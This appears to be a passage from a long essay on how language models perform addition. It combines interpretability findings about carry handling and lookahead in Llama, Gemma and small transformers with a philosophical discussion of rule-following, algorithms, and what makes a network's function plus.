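The best evidence about Llama's mechanism above 300 comes from the groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds that Baeumel and colleagues found in *Modular Arithmetic*, using three-digit numbers whose sum also has three digits. The table sets Llama3-8B beside two other models. It gives the percentage of additions in which copying one group's activity from another sum produced the intended answer:

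| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

In Llama3-8B, copying the hundreds group raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.23 to 45.79 per cent, while no other mixture of digits gained more than about 5 percentage points. The weaker results for Llama3-70B may mean that, in the larger model, more neurons outside the groups can still produce the original digit.

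These experiments extend the tested range to larger numbers, but their main data contain no sums that require carrying. Only about a third of the ordered pairs of three-digit numbers with a three-digit sum (108,900 of 320,400) can be added without carrying.

The groups also don't usually pass on a carry. When the researchers copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578, the probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582, which would include a carry. They conclude that separate parts of the model probably handle carries. Those parts must work well, since Llama3-8B makes almost no errors on three-digit sums with carries, but the researchers did not find them. A rough estimate of the sum, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, could handle the carries.

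### Looking one column ahead

Models that write one digit at a time, such as Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma 2 models, have a different problem. To add 147 and 255, they must write the 4 of 402 first, although it depends on a carry that begins in the units column. Baeumel and colleagues propose that such models take account of only one column to the right of the digit they are about to write.

Let t be the total of the digits in that next column and m the largest carry that could enter it from the right. The carry out of the column then lies between these two values, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

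⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + m) / 10⌋

If the two agree, one column is enough to settle the carry. If they differ, the proposed rule picks one of them at random.

With two numbers, m is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens column gives 4 + 9 = 13, or 14 with a carry from the units. Either total passes on a 1, so the rule correctly gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 as the first digit of 440. In 147 + 255, the tens column gives 4 + 5 = 9, which passes on nothing, or 10 with a carry from the units, which passes on a 1. The rule therefore chooses at random between 3 and 4 for the first digit, and half of the time it misses the correct answer, 402.

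Adding more numbers makes this situation more common, because the carries can be larger. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28 and the units could carry up to 3, so the rule does not determine whether to carry 2 or 3 into the hundreds. The first digit comes out as 8 or 9.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4 per cent of sums of two numbers, 87.8 per cent with four and 54 per cent with eleven. The accuracy of Mistral and Gemma 2 followed this decline closely, but was lower than predicted with eight to ten numbers. However, the calculation treats every possible column total as equally common. With random digits, 9 is the most common total for two numbers and comes up in a tenth of cases, so the rule should be right in only about 95 per cent of those sums, and the same correction gives about 85 per cent for four numbers.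 Gemma 2 9B got the first digit right in 98.8 per cent of sums of two numbers, more than either calculation predicts.

The researchers also tested five kinds of sum separately, with 100 examples of each. The table gives the percentage of correct first digits.

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
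| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Tens total 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 77 | 68 | 94 |
| Tens total 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 75 | 80 |

The errors occur where the rule predicts, but there are too few of them. A model with no information about the units when it wrote the first digit would add a carry equally often in the last two rows, so its two scores would add up to about 100. They add up to 148 for Mistral, 143 for Gemma 2 2B and 174 for Gemma 2 9B, so each model must have some information about the units.

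A rough estimate of size might account for this better than a strict lookahead. The first digit of 147 + 255 depends on whether 47 + 55 reaches 100. When the tens total 9, the two-digit endings add up to between 90 and 108, close enough to 100 that a rough estimate would often fail but still beat chance. The wrong answers also fit. After wrongly starting 246 + 155 = 401 with a 3, the models tended to continue to 391, which is closer to the true sum than 301. A sum like 149 + 249 could help decide between the explanations. Its tens total 8, so a one-column lookahead correctly rules out a carry, but 49 + 49 = 98 is close enough to 100 that a rough estimate might fail. Baeumel and colleagues do not report results for such sums separately.

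An experiment on Gemma 2 9B gives causal evidence that the next column matters. Copying the activity of the tens group from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578, where they do not, lowered the probability that the first digit would be 5 by 49.6 percentage points and raised the probability of 6 by 48.8. In Llama3-8B, copying the tens group mostly changed the tens digit instead. The same digit position can therefore play different roles in models that split numbers differently.

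### Where Llama's tokens run out

Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and Llama3-8B had no difficulty with sums that have cascading carries, such as 246 + 155. To create the same difficulty for Llama, Baeumel and colleagues used six-digit sums, in which each number and the answer take two tokens. For 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, Llama has to write 223 before 016, and the final 3 in 223 is correct only because 382 + 634 is more than 999.

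Llama3-70B got the thousands digit right in 79 per cent of sums without carries. This fell to 67 per cent when the hundreds column produced a carry alone, and to 48 per cent when the hundreds totalled 9 and the carry came from the tens. Llama3-8B showed the same sharp drop. A rough estimate could also get the thousands digit wrong in these last cases, because the total is close to 1,000, as in 382 + 634 = 1,016.

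Carrying explains only some of the errors. Even with no carries, Llama3-70B got the first digit right in just 70 per cent of six-digit sums, so it answered at most 70 per cent of them correctly. Reliability therefore drops steeply between three-digit and six-digit sums, at least for a base model given a bare sum with no examples. The lookahead does not explain these carry-free errors on numbers too long for a single token.

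### A small transformer that carries correctly

Transformers can handle long carries despite these failures, as Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) show in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. They trained a transformer with two layers and three attention heads per layer only on sums of two five-digit numbers. It reads and writes single digits from left to right, so it faces the same difficulty as Gemma. In 55555 + 44445 = 100000, for example, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that passes through every column.

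The network's method starts by sorting each column into one of three states. A total of 10 or more definitely produces a carry, a total of 8 or less definitely does not, and a total of 9 produces one only if a carry arrives from the right. The network then combines the states, so that

a column carries if its total is 10 or more, or if its total is 9 and the column to its right carries.

In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12 and produce a carry. The tens add up to 9, so they pass the carry on, and the first digit of the answer is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. This works without guessing, however many columns the carry crosses.

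To check this account, the researchers replaced the output of each attention head and MLP with its average, one token position at a time, and recorded which sums the network then got wrong. Several of these outputs also fell into clusters that matched the three states. The explanation of how the MLPs combine the states is still a hypothesis, although the tests of the individual parts fit it. The network makes at most about one error in a million sums. An earlier one-layer version, which got about 99 per cent right, could pass a carry across two columns but failed on 77778 + 22222, where the carry has to go further. Seven more two-layer networks, for numbers of 5, 6 or 10 digits, learned the same method.

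There are ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers if leading zeros are allowed, far too many to test. Training used 30,000 batches of 64 sums, fewer than two million examples. Quirke and colleagues can make a claim about all ten billion pairs because they know what the parts of the circuit do in each kind of case, including the rare ones. Understanding a circuit can therefore justify confidence in untested sums, provided the circuit handles them the same way as the tested ones.

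The result shows that a tiny transformer can learn exact carrying, so the architecture alone does not explain why pretrained models fail. It doesn't show that any pretrained model has learned this method. Quirke and colleagues trained their networks on a single task, with an unlimited supply of sums and extra examples of rare long carries. Pretrained models don't get such focused training, and Llama also processes numbers three digits at a time. Each small network has a fixed number of input positions, so the claim about the five-digit network applies only to numbers of up to five digits.

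### Longer sums in models from 2024 and 2025

Strictly, addition takes a single pass only when the answer fits in one token. A model that writes three digits per token needs at least seven passes for a 20-digit answer, even if it writes no intermediate steps. Studies of more recent models mostly test such long answers.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100 per cent in every system except a version of Gemini that could run code. Most systems already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The researchers do not report switching off hidden reasoning, so these results do not measure what the models can do without working.

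Two kinds of error account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, in which the model shifts one number sideways before adding, for example by turning 555555 + 123456 into 5555550 + 123456. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted by three digits, which matches the size of their tokens, while the Gemini models, which seem to use single-digit tokens, typically shifted by one. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end.

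The other kind is a close carry error, where a column totals 9 and the model carries anyway, or totals 10 and it does not. This resembles the pattern in Mistral and Gemma 2. About a fifth of columns are close in this sense. Bie and colleagues found that such errors often behave as if each close column had the same independent chance p of going wrong, so that a sum with n of them comes out right with probability

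(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 1 per cent, a 75-digit sum with 15 close columns would come out right about 86 per cent of the time.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* that errors are not independent. They tested Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on addition without tools, with ten sums in each prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect for short numbers, but as the numbers got longer it collapsed faster than it would with a fixed error rate per digit. This result may be compatible with that of Bie and colleagues, who tested independence only for close carry errors, on sums with exactly 15 close columns. Hou and colleagues counted every error and varied the length. A model could make independent carry errors at any one length and still have a higher error rate, or more misalignments, in longer sums.

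*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) has the most useful figures on how well models add without reasoning first. It compares the same models with different amounts of reasoning, and scores them by the percentage of additions that match the correct answer in the first 15 significant digits.

| Model | Maximal reasoning | Minimal or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
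| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 92.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 92.0 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0 | 72.2 |

Llama 4 Maverick, tested only without reasoning, scored 50.0. The study's scores show that a model's range depends on whether it is allowed to write out its working, but they are not split by number of digits, so they don't show where each model's reliable range ends.

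These studies all test models from 2024 or 2025, without examining their internals. Nikankin, Ameisen, Feucht, Baeumel and their colleagues mapped addition circuits in pretrained models from 2024 or earlier. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma 2 both go wrong when a column totals 9 or 10, but their mechanisms may differ, because column addition with occasional slips and a rough estimate of size could both produce errors there.

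## Whether one function requires one algorithm

Language models appear to add in several ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku looks up pairs of last digits and estimates the size of the sum separately, while Llama-3.1-8B probably adds angles. Both also use many narrow heuristics. Someone might conclude that such models have no rule of addition at all:

1. A network computes plus because of its internals only if they contain a procedure for adding.
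2. The circuits that researchers have found contain only narrow detectors and partial calculations.
3. So nothing inside the network makes the function it computes plus.

The argument reasonably holds that a pupil who adds differs from a clerk who reads a wall chart because the pupil follows a procedure. But it also assumes that detectors and partial calculations can't together form a procedure for adding. A residue number system consists of partial calculations, and it adds correctly. In Llama, 28 neurons in one layer do much of the adding both in plain sums and in questions about dates and times, which looks more like a shared procedure than a collection of detectors.

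That evidence comes from one model, though, and it has gaps. Even if it is misleading and Llama has only a bag of heuristics, Llama's function could still be plus.

### What a cash register computes, and how

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a cash register to distinguish what a system computes, and why, from how it does so. The register computes addition, which suits a shop because a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, and the order of the goods shouldn't change the bill. It could store prices as decimal digits and carry from right to left, or store them in binary and follow different steps. Marr treated how physical parts carry out these steps as a further question.

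Two cash registers can use different methods and give the same total for every basket of goods, and nobody would say that only one of them adds. So computing plus can't require any particular algorithm. A defender of the argument could reply that it requires only some procedure for adding.

A system may not need any algorithm for adding to be judged by whether it adds correctly. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss "Blockhead", an imaginary system by the philosopher Ned Block that seems intelligent because it looks up its replies in an enormous table. A cash register could be built the same way, with a stored total for each of the million pairs of prices below £10. It would contain no procedure for adding, but if it charged £8 for two items at £3.50, the shopkeeper would complain that it had added them up wrongly, and a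 repairer would correct the entry.

The shopkeeper judges the register by the standard of addition because of what she uses it for. A defender of the argument can fairly say that her use is not inside the register, and that the argument was only about internals. But that makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds, because a network's function could be plus even if nothing inside the network makes it plus.

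### The Pentium chip that divided wrongly

The Intel Pentium's division bug shows how much can depend on facts outside a machine. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that the processor got some divisions wrong. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, it gave about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. The chip used a method similar to long division and looked up each digit of the quotient in a table, where five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, but it eventually agreed to replace the chips.

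We could define a function that matches division except on the faulty pairs, where it takes the values the Pentium returned. The chip computed this function without error. But even Intel said the chip divided wrongly, because its engineers had meant the five table entries to hold a 2. If another company had ordered an identical chip and wanted those results, perhaps as a hidden signature to expose copies, the chip would have had no fault.

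Intel intended the chip to return correct quotients, whatever method it used to divide. If the engineers had switched to a different method, a wrong quotient would still have been an error.

The Pentium's wiring is some evidence of what the chip was for. An engineer who knew nothing of Intel's plans could work out that the chip's repeated steps yield a quotient whenever the table supplies the right digit, and that they fail at five entries. She would have good reason to call the chip a faulty divider, though she could be wrong. The Pentium also follows a procedure for division even though no single table entry divides, so the fact that no single heuristic neuron adds doesn't rule out a procedure for addition in a language model.

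Kripke's sceptic would then ask what made it true that Intel's engineers meant division. Their intention explains how a standard that people already have can apply to a chip, but not how people come to have one.

### What could replace the designers' intention

Nobody at Meta specified how Llama should add. Meta's engineers trained it to predict the next token, and arithmetic was one of many abilities that helped it do that. So if Llama's wrong sums are errors, something other than a designer's plan for addition must make them errors.

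Beckmann and Queloz describe two candidates from the philosophical literature on concepts. On one view, it is enough that other people assess a system's outputs as right or wrong, which they plausibly do both during a model's training and when they use it. On the other, a state inside the system can itself be wrong if it has the function of representing something. Philosophers who hold this view often explain functions by a history of selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training is also a form of selection and gives a model's internal states functions in the same sense.

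For addition, this account would give each part of the mechanism its own function. Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 presumably survived training because raising the scores of numbers ending in 5 improved the model's predictions. If so, raising those scores is its function, and it would malfunction if it started to favour numbers ending in 4. The account doesn't require a single algorithm, because thousands of heuristic neurons could each have a small function of this kind, and the answer they produce together could still be right or wrong.

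Training selects for predicting text, and text contains mistakes and jokes. In a passage about George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the best continuation of "2 + 2 =" may well be 5. Selection during training therefore justifies judging the network by correct addition only where the training text was correct. Judging it by what users want avoids this problem, since someone who types "36 + 59 =" usually wants the sum, but the standard then lies entirely outside the network.

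### How people add

If having a rule required a single procedure, most people would have no rule for addition either. *Materials count*, a study of young children, describes four strategies. To add 4 and 3, a child may count to 4, count to 3 and then count everything from 1 to 7, or she may start at 4 and count 5, 6, 7. She may break a sum into easier ones, turning 4 + 7 into 4 + 6 and then adding 1. Or she may remember the answer. Children tend to move from counting everything towards the other three strategies in their first school years, but they may use several at any one time.

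Adults mix strategies too. Psychologists used to build their models on the assumption that adults always recall the answers to simple sums, an assumption that LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996), in *Selection of procedures in mental addition*, set out to reassess. They observed recall for 71 per cent of sums with one-digit numbers, according to *Give or Take*, a later experiment in which people also reported how they had solved each problem. The later experiment's own figures, in per cent, were:

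| Reported strategy | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 62.83 | 64.43 |
| Counting | 23.72 | 21.19 |
| Transforming the problem | 9.58 | 9.88 |
| Other | 3.87 | 4.50 |

The choice of strategy also depends on the sum, although an average like this could, on its own, come from a population in which each person sticks to one strategy. *Decade effects in mental addition* cites LeFevre and colleagues' finding that people are more likely to count when two digits add up to more than 10. It adds that people often solve sums like 6 + 7 in two steps, first reaching 10 and then 13. In a model by the psychologists Robert Siegler and Christopher Shipley, people choose whichever strategy is likely to be fast and accurate for the problem.

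The percentages are based on people's own reports of what they did. Some psychologists think very fast counting can feel like remembering, so the true share of recall may be lower.

People also estimate. In 1999 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported in *Science* that bilingual people who had practised exact sums in one language were slower at them in the other, whereas their practice at approximate sums carried over with no loss of speed. The researchers took this to mean that exact answers depend on language and estimates on a separate sense of quantity. This only loosely resembles what Haiku does, because a person typically uses an estimate instead of an exact method, or to check one, while Haiku combines a rough size and a last digit in the same answer.

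An adult may remember 6 + 3, count on for 9 + 2 and split 6 + 7 into easier sums. It is much more plausible that she has one rule for addition and uses three procedures than that she has no rule because she lacks a single procedure. A child who used to count 6 + 3 and now remembers it has changed her method, but nobody thinks she has changed what she means by "plus". Kripke's sceptic would also say that the adult has no rule, but his argument doesn't depend on her using several procedures, since it applies equally to someone who always counts.

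### A general method in reserve

A defender of the requirement might say that people differ from a bag of heuristics because they can fall back on a general method. Counting and column addition on paper both work for any two whole numbers, given enough time. If someone remembers 6 + 7 as 14 and then counts to 13, she concludes that her memory was wrong. She uses the general method to correct her shortcuts, which seems to make them all ways of doing one thing.

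Nobody has shown that a pretrained model, answering in a single pass, has a general method it can fall back on or use to correct its heuristics. For instance, when Ameisen and colleagues disrupted the pathway Haiku uses to compute the last digit, it gave the wrong answer, 98, with confidence.

Still, having a general method in reserve can't be what makes plus the standard for judging someone's answers. Someone who remembers all the one-digit sums but can no longer count after an injury still makes a mistake if she says that 6 + 7 is 14. The reply also doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who can reinterpret counting as quounting. But a general method does give us a better reason to trust someone's answers to new sums.

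### Evans's language of 100 sentences

If many procedures can compute the same function, we need a way to tell a structured ability from a long list of separate abilities. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test in 1981, and Wright (1986) explains and criticises it in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*

Evans imagines a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each of its 100 sentences joins one predicate to one name. If a names John and F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald. One theory of this language lists the meanings of all 100 sentences. A second theory has 21 statements: one for each name, giving what it refers to, one for each predicate, giving what it applies to, and one stating that a sentence is true if the named thing satisfies the predicate.

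Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so a speaker's verdicts cannot show which one describes her. Evans looked instead at the causes of her verdicts. If the list describes her, she has 100 separate internal states, one for each sentence. If the structured theory describes her, she has only 20. Her response to any sentence then involves two of these states, and each state is involved in her responses to ten sentences. Two kinds of evidence would favour the structured theory. She would understand new sentences as soon as she had met their parts in others. And if she lost her grasp of Fa through illness or forgetting, she would tend to lose other sentences containing F or a, up to 19 in all, counting Fa.

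Losing abilities together is only a sign of a shared cause, since ten lamps on one fuse can go out together even though each has its own bulb. Martin Davies refined the account by requiring that a single internal mechanism explain every response that fits the pattern. He called this structure tacit knowledge, placed it between storing a rule explicitly and merely behaving in a way that fits it, and denied that neural networks could have it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's account to language models and thinks that transformers can have tacit knowledge and that some probably do. Her evidence includes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's internals so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then also wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

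Wright objects that Evans's evidence doesn't favour a theory of meaning over a list of meanings. We could keep the list of 100 meanings and add, as a plain causal claim, that one brain state is involved in every sentence containing a. The pattern of learning and loss wouldn't force us to say that this state concerns what a refers to. Similarly, a sceptic about networks could accept that 28 neurons take part in thousands of sums but deny that this amounts to a rule. This objection is easier to answer for sums than for Evans's small language, because no list of sums is complete. The claim that certain neurons add, if it is true, predicts the answer to an unlisted sum, which the claim that they take part in it does not.

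Wright also notices that Evans needs only 20 states for 21 statements, because the statement about how names and predicates combine has no state of its own. Evans built it into the others by defining knowledge of a name as a disposition to combine it correctly with any predicate the speaker knows. For sums, the way the numbers combine is what makes the operation addition, so a test of arithmetic has to examine how they combine separately from the rest.

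### What fails together and what arrives together

The depot's wall chart shows why. If damp destroys the row for 7, ten sums disappear together, as Evans's test requires of a structured ability. But the same ten cells would disappear if the chart's numbers were random. The loss shows that 7 is a unit in the chart, but it gives no evidence about adding.

A person can also add 7 and 8 with two rulers, by placing the end of one against the 7 on the other and reading the number opposite its 8, which is 15. If the maker printed the sliding ruler's scale a centimetre too far along, all 100 sums come out one too high. Damage to a row of the chart never shifts all the sums this way. So to find out whether a system adds, it helps to disturb the step where it combines the numbers and see whether all the answers shift together.

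None of the studies of language models set out to run Evans's test, so applying it to their results is an inference. In Llama3-8B, switching off the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy more on the sums that fit it than on other sums. So sums fail in groups, which counts against a list of separately stored answers. But the effect is only partial, since accuracy on the matching sums fell by less than a third. Like the rows of the chart, these groups could also exist in a system that doesn't add.

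The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are stronger evidence, because without them the model did worse on plain sums and on questions about dates and times. Davies requires more than tasks failing together, and Feucht and colleagues could also copy a result from one task into another. That is hard to explain if the tasks share only a component that they need but that does none of the calculation. Shifting Llama's position on its number circles gave a less clear result, because it worked only on average and with an unnaturally strong signal.

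A small network provides the clearest example of learning. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, where 55 + 71 gives 13, the remainder when 126 is divided by 113. The network soon got all its training sums right but few of the sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. It began getting these sums right at more or less the same time, as someone would after learning a rule.

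At various points in training, the researchers also switched off the circuit that adds angles, and then everything except that circuit. They found that the circuit had been forming while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. For part of its training, the network therefore contained both memorised answers and a general method. It would be odd to say that it had no function during that time because it had two ways of computing it.

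There is no comparable evidence for a large pretrained model. Nikankin and colleagues showed that the heuristic neurons in Pythia-6.9B accumulated gradually, but they did not report which sums the model mastered at the same time. A close match to Evans's test would be to teach a model a made-up symbol for 59 using a handful of sums, then test it on the rest. If the model could immediately add the new symbol to any number it already handles, and not only do the sums it had practised, it would have learned a part that fits into a structure rather than a list.

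### Whether a bag can be an algorithm

Loose definitions can make this question trivial. A bag of heuristics checks every pattern, adds up the scores and chooses the number with the highest total. If any definite procedure is an algorithm, this is one, and so is looking up a cell in a chart. The opposite claim, that networks are nothing but heuristics, can be just as empty. If a heuristic is any simple function that feeds into others, a pocket calculator is a bag of heuristics too. The claim rules something out only if it comes with limits, such as requiring that we can understand each heuristic without reference to more than a few others.

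A more useful standard requires a description that is much shorter than a list of the answers, applies to every case in the same way, and explains why the answers are sums. Some bags of heuristics could meet this standard. A complete set of rules for remainders, combined with rules for rough size, would explain why the sum gets the highest score, because the remainder of a sum depends only on the remainders of the numbers being added. An incomplete set would be right only where enough of its rules happened to overlap.

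Errors can help distinguish a patchwork of rules from a general procedure. Rules picked up from common examples should work best on common sums, while a procedure that runs imprecisely should fail where its steps are hard. Mistral-7B and the Gemma 2 models went wrong mostly on sums whose tens digits total 9, such as 246 + 155. That sum is unlikely to be much rarer in text than 236 + 125, which they nearly always got right. This suggests that the models use a general procedure with a weak point. The procedure could be column addition or one that relies on a rough estimate of size.

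### Whether a bag can be understanding

Some critics go further and deny that models built from heuristics understand anything. Beckmann and Queloz partly disagree. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and its highest form to be a grasp of the principle that connects many separate facts. They think Nanda's small network understands modular addition in this way, because it replaced memorised sums with a compact circuit that produces them all. They accept that the circuit is fixed once training ends, but they think a network can grasp a principle even if it can't discover new ones on the spot.

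Large language models are a harder case for them. They describe such a model as a "motley mix of mechanisms" that run in parallel, from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to circuits that embody a principle. The output combines the results of a great many mechanisms that vary widely in competence and rarely interact. They give ordinary addition as an example, in which the model calculates remainders and rough size separately.

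Beckmann and Queloz concede that people also rely on shortcuts and parallel processes. But they argue that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many things, and that this is why we can trust someone who understands. A model's good performance doesn't show whether a principle or many shortcuts produced it. Even when researchers find a principled circuit, other mechanisms may outweigh it. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms, in which a circuit that correctly tracks logical form competes with others that respond to content. The model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit.

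This is a good reason to be cautious about trusting a model, but a weaker reason to deny that it understands addition. In the syllogism case, the shortcuts work against the principle, because a premise's plausibility has no bearing on whether the argument is valid. In Haiku, the rough size and the last digit are both facts about the sum, and each excludes wrong answers that the other allows. The small network that Beckmann and Queloz credit with understanding works similarly. It adds on circles of five different frequencies at once, and a single circle often gives several candidate answers high scores. If parallel partial calculations ruled out understanding, that network would not understand addition either.

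## What could make the function plus beyond the covered sums

Someone may accept that addition needs no particular algorithm and still doubt that a network's function is plus. Researchers have traced addition circuits only on limited ranges of numbers, and the circuits may do something else outside them. This suggests a second argument:

1. Researchers have shown that the mechanism produces sums only within a limited range (the covered sums).
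2. Infinitely many functions agree with plus on the covered sums and differ from it elsewhere.
3. So nothing about the mechanism makes the network's function plus instead of one of the others.

The second premise is simple mathematics. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* illustrates it with a child who continues the series 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111. Her rule is to list the solutions of

(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7)(x − 111) = 0

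and by that rule she has made no mistake. A finite list of sums leaves just as much freedom.

The first premise is true of every pretrained model in these studies. In Llama3-8B, for example, the tests of the heuristic neurons stop at operands of 300. The conclusion is slightly too strong, because a mechanism may have features that are relevant to sums outside its tested range. But those features are only one of several things that could make the function plus, and all of them have problems.

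### A system that answers 190 to 150 + 70

Suppose a small network has learned to add two numbers from 0 to 99. One part works out the last digit of the sum from the last digits of the two numbers. Another part uses twenty units to find the band of ten that contains the sum. The first unit is always active, the second becomes active when the sum reaches 10, the third when it reaches 20, and so on up to 190. The highest active unit gives the band. The largest sum in training was 99 + 99 = 198, so the network never developed a unit for 200.

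The network can also read larger numbers, and then it answers like this:

| Problem | Last digit | Band | Answer | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 5 | 90 to 99 | 95 | 95 |
| 99 + 99 | 8 | 190 to 199 | 198 | 198 |
| 150 + 49 | 9 | 190 to 199 | 199 | 199 |
| 150 + 70 | 0 | 190 to 199 | 190 | 220 |
| 999 + 999 | 8 | 190 to 199 | 198 | 1,998 |

There is no doubt about what the network does with 150 + 70. Its wiring settles that it answers 190. But did it add wrongly, or did it correctly compute a different function? The obvious candidate is one we can call the capped sum:

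capped sum of x and y = x + y, if x + y is less than 200

capped sum of x and y = 190 + the last digit of x + y, otherwise

Capping a sum is sometimes correct. Image editors commonly store brightness as a number from 0 to 255, so a program that adds 100 to a brightness of 200 may return 255, the brightest value available, which is what its users want.

Looking inside the network does not immediately help. On the covered sums, the last of the twenty units is active whenever the sum is from 190 to 198. A researcher could label it "the sum is in the 190s" or "the sum is 190 or more", since both labels fit every covered sum. The unit misfires on 150 + 70 if the first label is right, but works correctly if the second is. She can see that the unit's threshold has no upper limit, but this only tells her when the unit is active, which is consistent with either label.

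### Every answer the network would give

Perhaps the network's function is whatever its outputs define. A network with fixed weights gives definite scores for every input it can accept, including inputs nobody has tried. On this view, the made-up network computes the capped sum, and 190 is correct. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* similarly describes a language model as always following one very complicated rule, the one in its weights, which reduces to a simple rule on certain inputs.

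But if a network's answers determined which function it computes, the network could never make a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her answers determine what she means by "+", she means a function without carrying, and 28 is right. Likewise, the roughly 2,700 wrong answers that Llama3-8B gives to sums of numbers up to 300 would all be correct values of some irregular function.

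The philosopher Jared Warren tries to allow for error by counting only normal situations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, a person means plus if she has a stable disposition to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of situations in which nothing is interfering with her thinking, so answers she gives when drunk or exhausted don't count. Critics reply that a person in a normal situation could mean some other function and give the sum by mistake. They argue that Warren could exclude this possibility only by requiring that she mean plus, which is what he set out to explain.

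Warren's proposal helps even less with a network. The nearest equivalent to drunkenness would be a hardware fault, but the made-up network answers 190 when everything is working. It is also disposed to give sums only up to 199, however normal the situation.

Another difficulty is that some numbers are too large to process at all. Simon Blackburn compares a person's ability to add with the fragility of a glass. The glass would break if someone struck it on a distant star, even though nobody can take it there, and a person may likewise be disposed to give the sum of numbers too large for her to grasp. Boghossian answers that the glass could be on the star without changing, whereas a person would need a vastly larger brain to handle such numbers. With a brain that size she might also beat the world chess champion, but that doesn't show she has the potential to do so now. His reply also applies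 to networks. The five-digit adder that Quirke and colleagues trained has no positions for a sixth digit, and a network with more positions would be a different network.

A language model's outputs also don't define a single function on pairs of numbers. The model maps texts to scores, and its answer can change with the wording around the sum. Someone has to choose a format and read the highest-scoring token as the answer, usually because they are interested in addition. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) claims more generally that the human problem a network seems to solve is only one of many interpretations of its output.

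This proposal doesn't depend on how the network produces its answers. A bag of heuristics and a clean algorithm with identical outputs would compute the same function, although a bag's errors might be harder to describe briefly.

### How the parts would continue

We could ask how the network's parts would naturally extend to larger numbers, rather than what the network actually does with them. The last-digit part already works for numbers of any size. It gives 0 for 150 + 70 and would give 1 for 4,386 + 7,215, both correct. If the band part extended too, the network would answer 220 for 150 + 70.

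But the band part stops after twenty units. To extend it, we would have to add a unit for 200, then one for 210, and so on. The spacing of the first twenty makes this the obvious choice, just as 9 is the obvious number after 1, 3, 5, 7, but we would be supplying the continuation ourselves.

A periodic part can cover fewer numbers than the formula that describes it. The formula for a circle of period 10 gives a position for every whole number, but Llama 3 has a separate learned vector for each number from 0 to 999 and no token for 1,000. Training had to put each of those vectors in the right place, so the network matches the researchers' formula only as far as its tokens go. A last-digit part could extend further in a model that tokenizes each digit separately, because it would need only the final digit of each number.

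Mathematics does offer a way to pin down a continuation. Two rules define addition for all whole numbers:

x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

The second rule lets us build every sum from a smaller one, and any function that obeys both rules everywhere is plus. Barman and colleagues think a learner needs two capacities to get from finitely many examples to a general rule, recursion of this kind and abstraction, which replaces particular numbers with variables. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) looks for comparable requirements that capture what it means to extend a function on lists consistently to longer lists. For instance, deleting every 3 from a list and then reversing it gives the same result as reversing it first and then deleting every 3.

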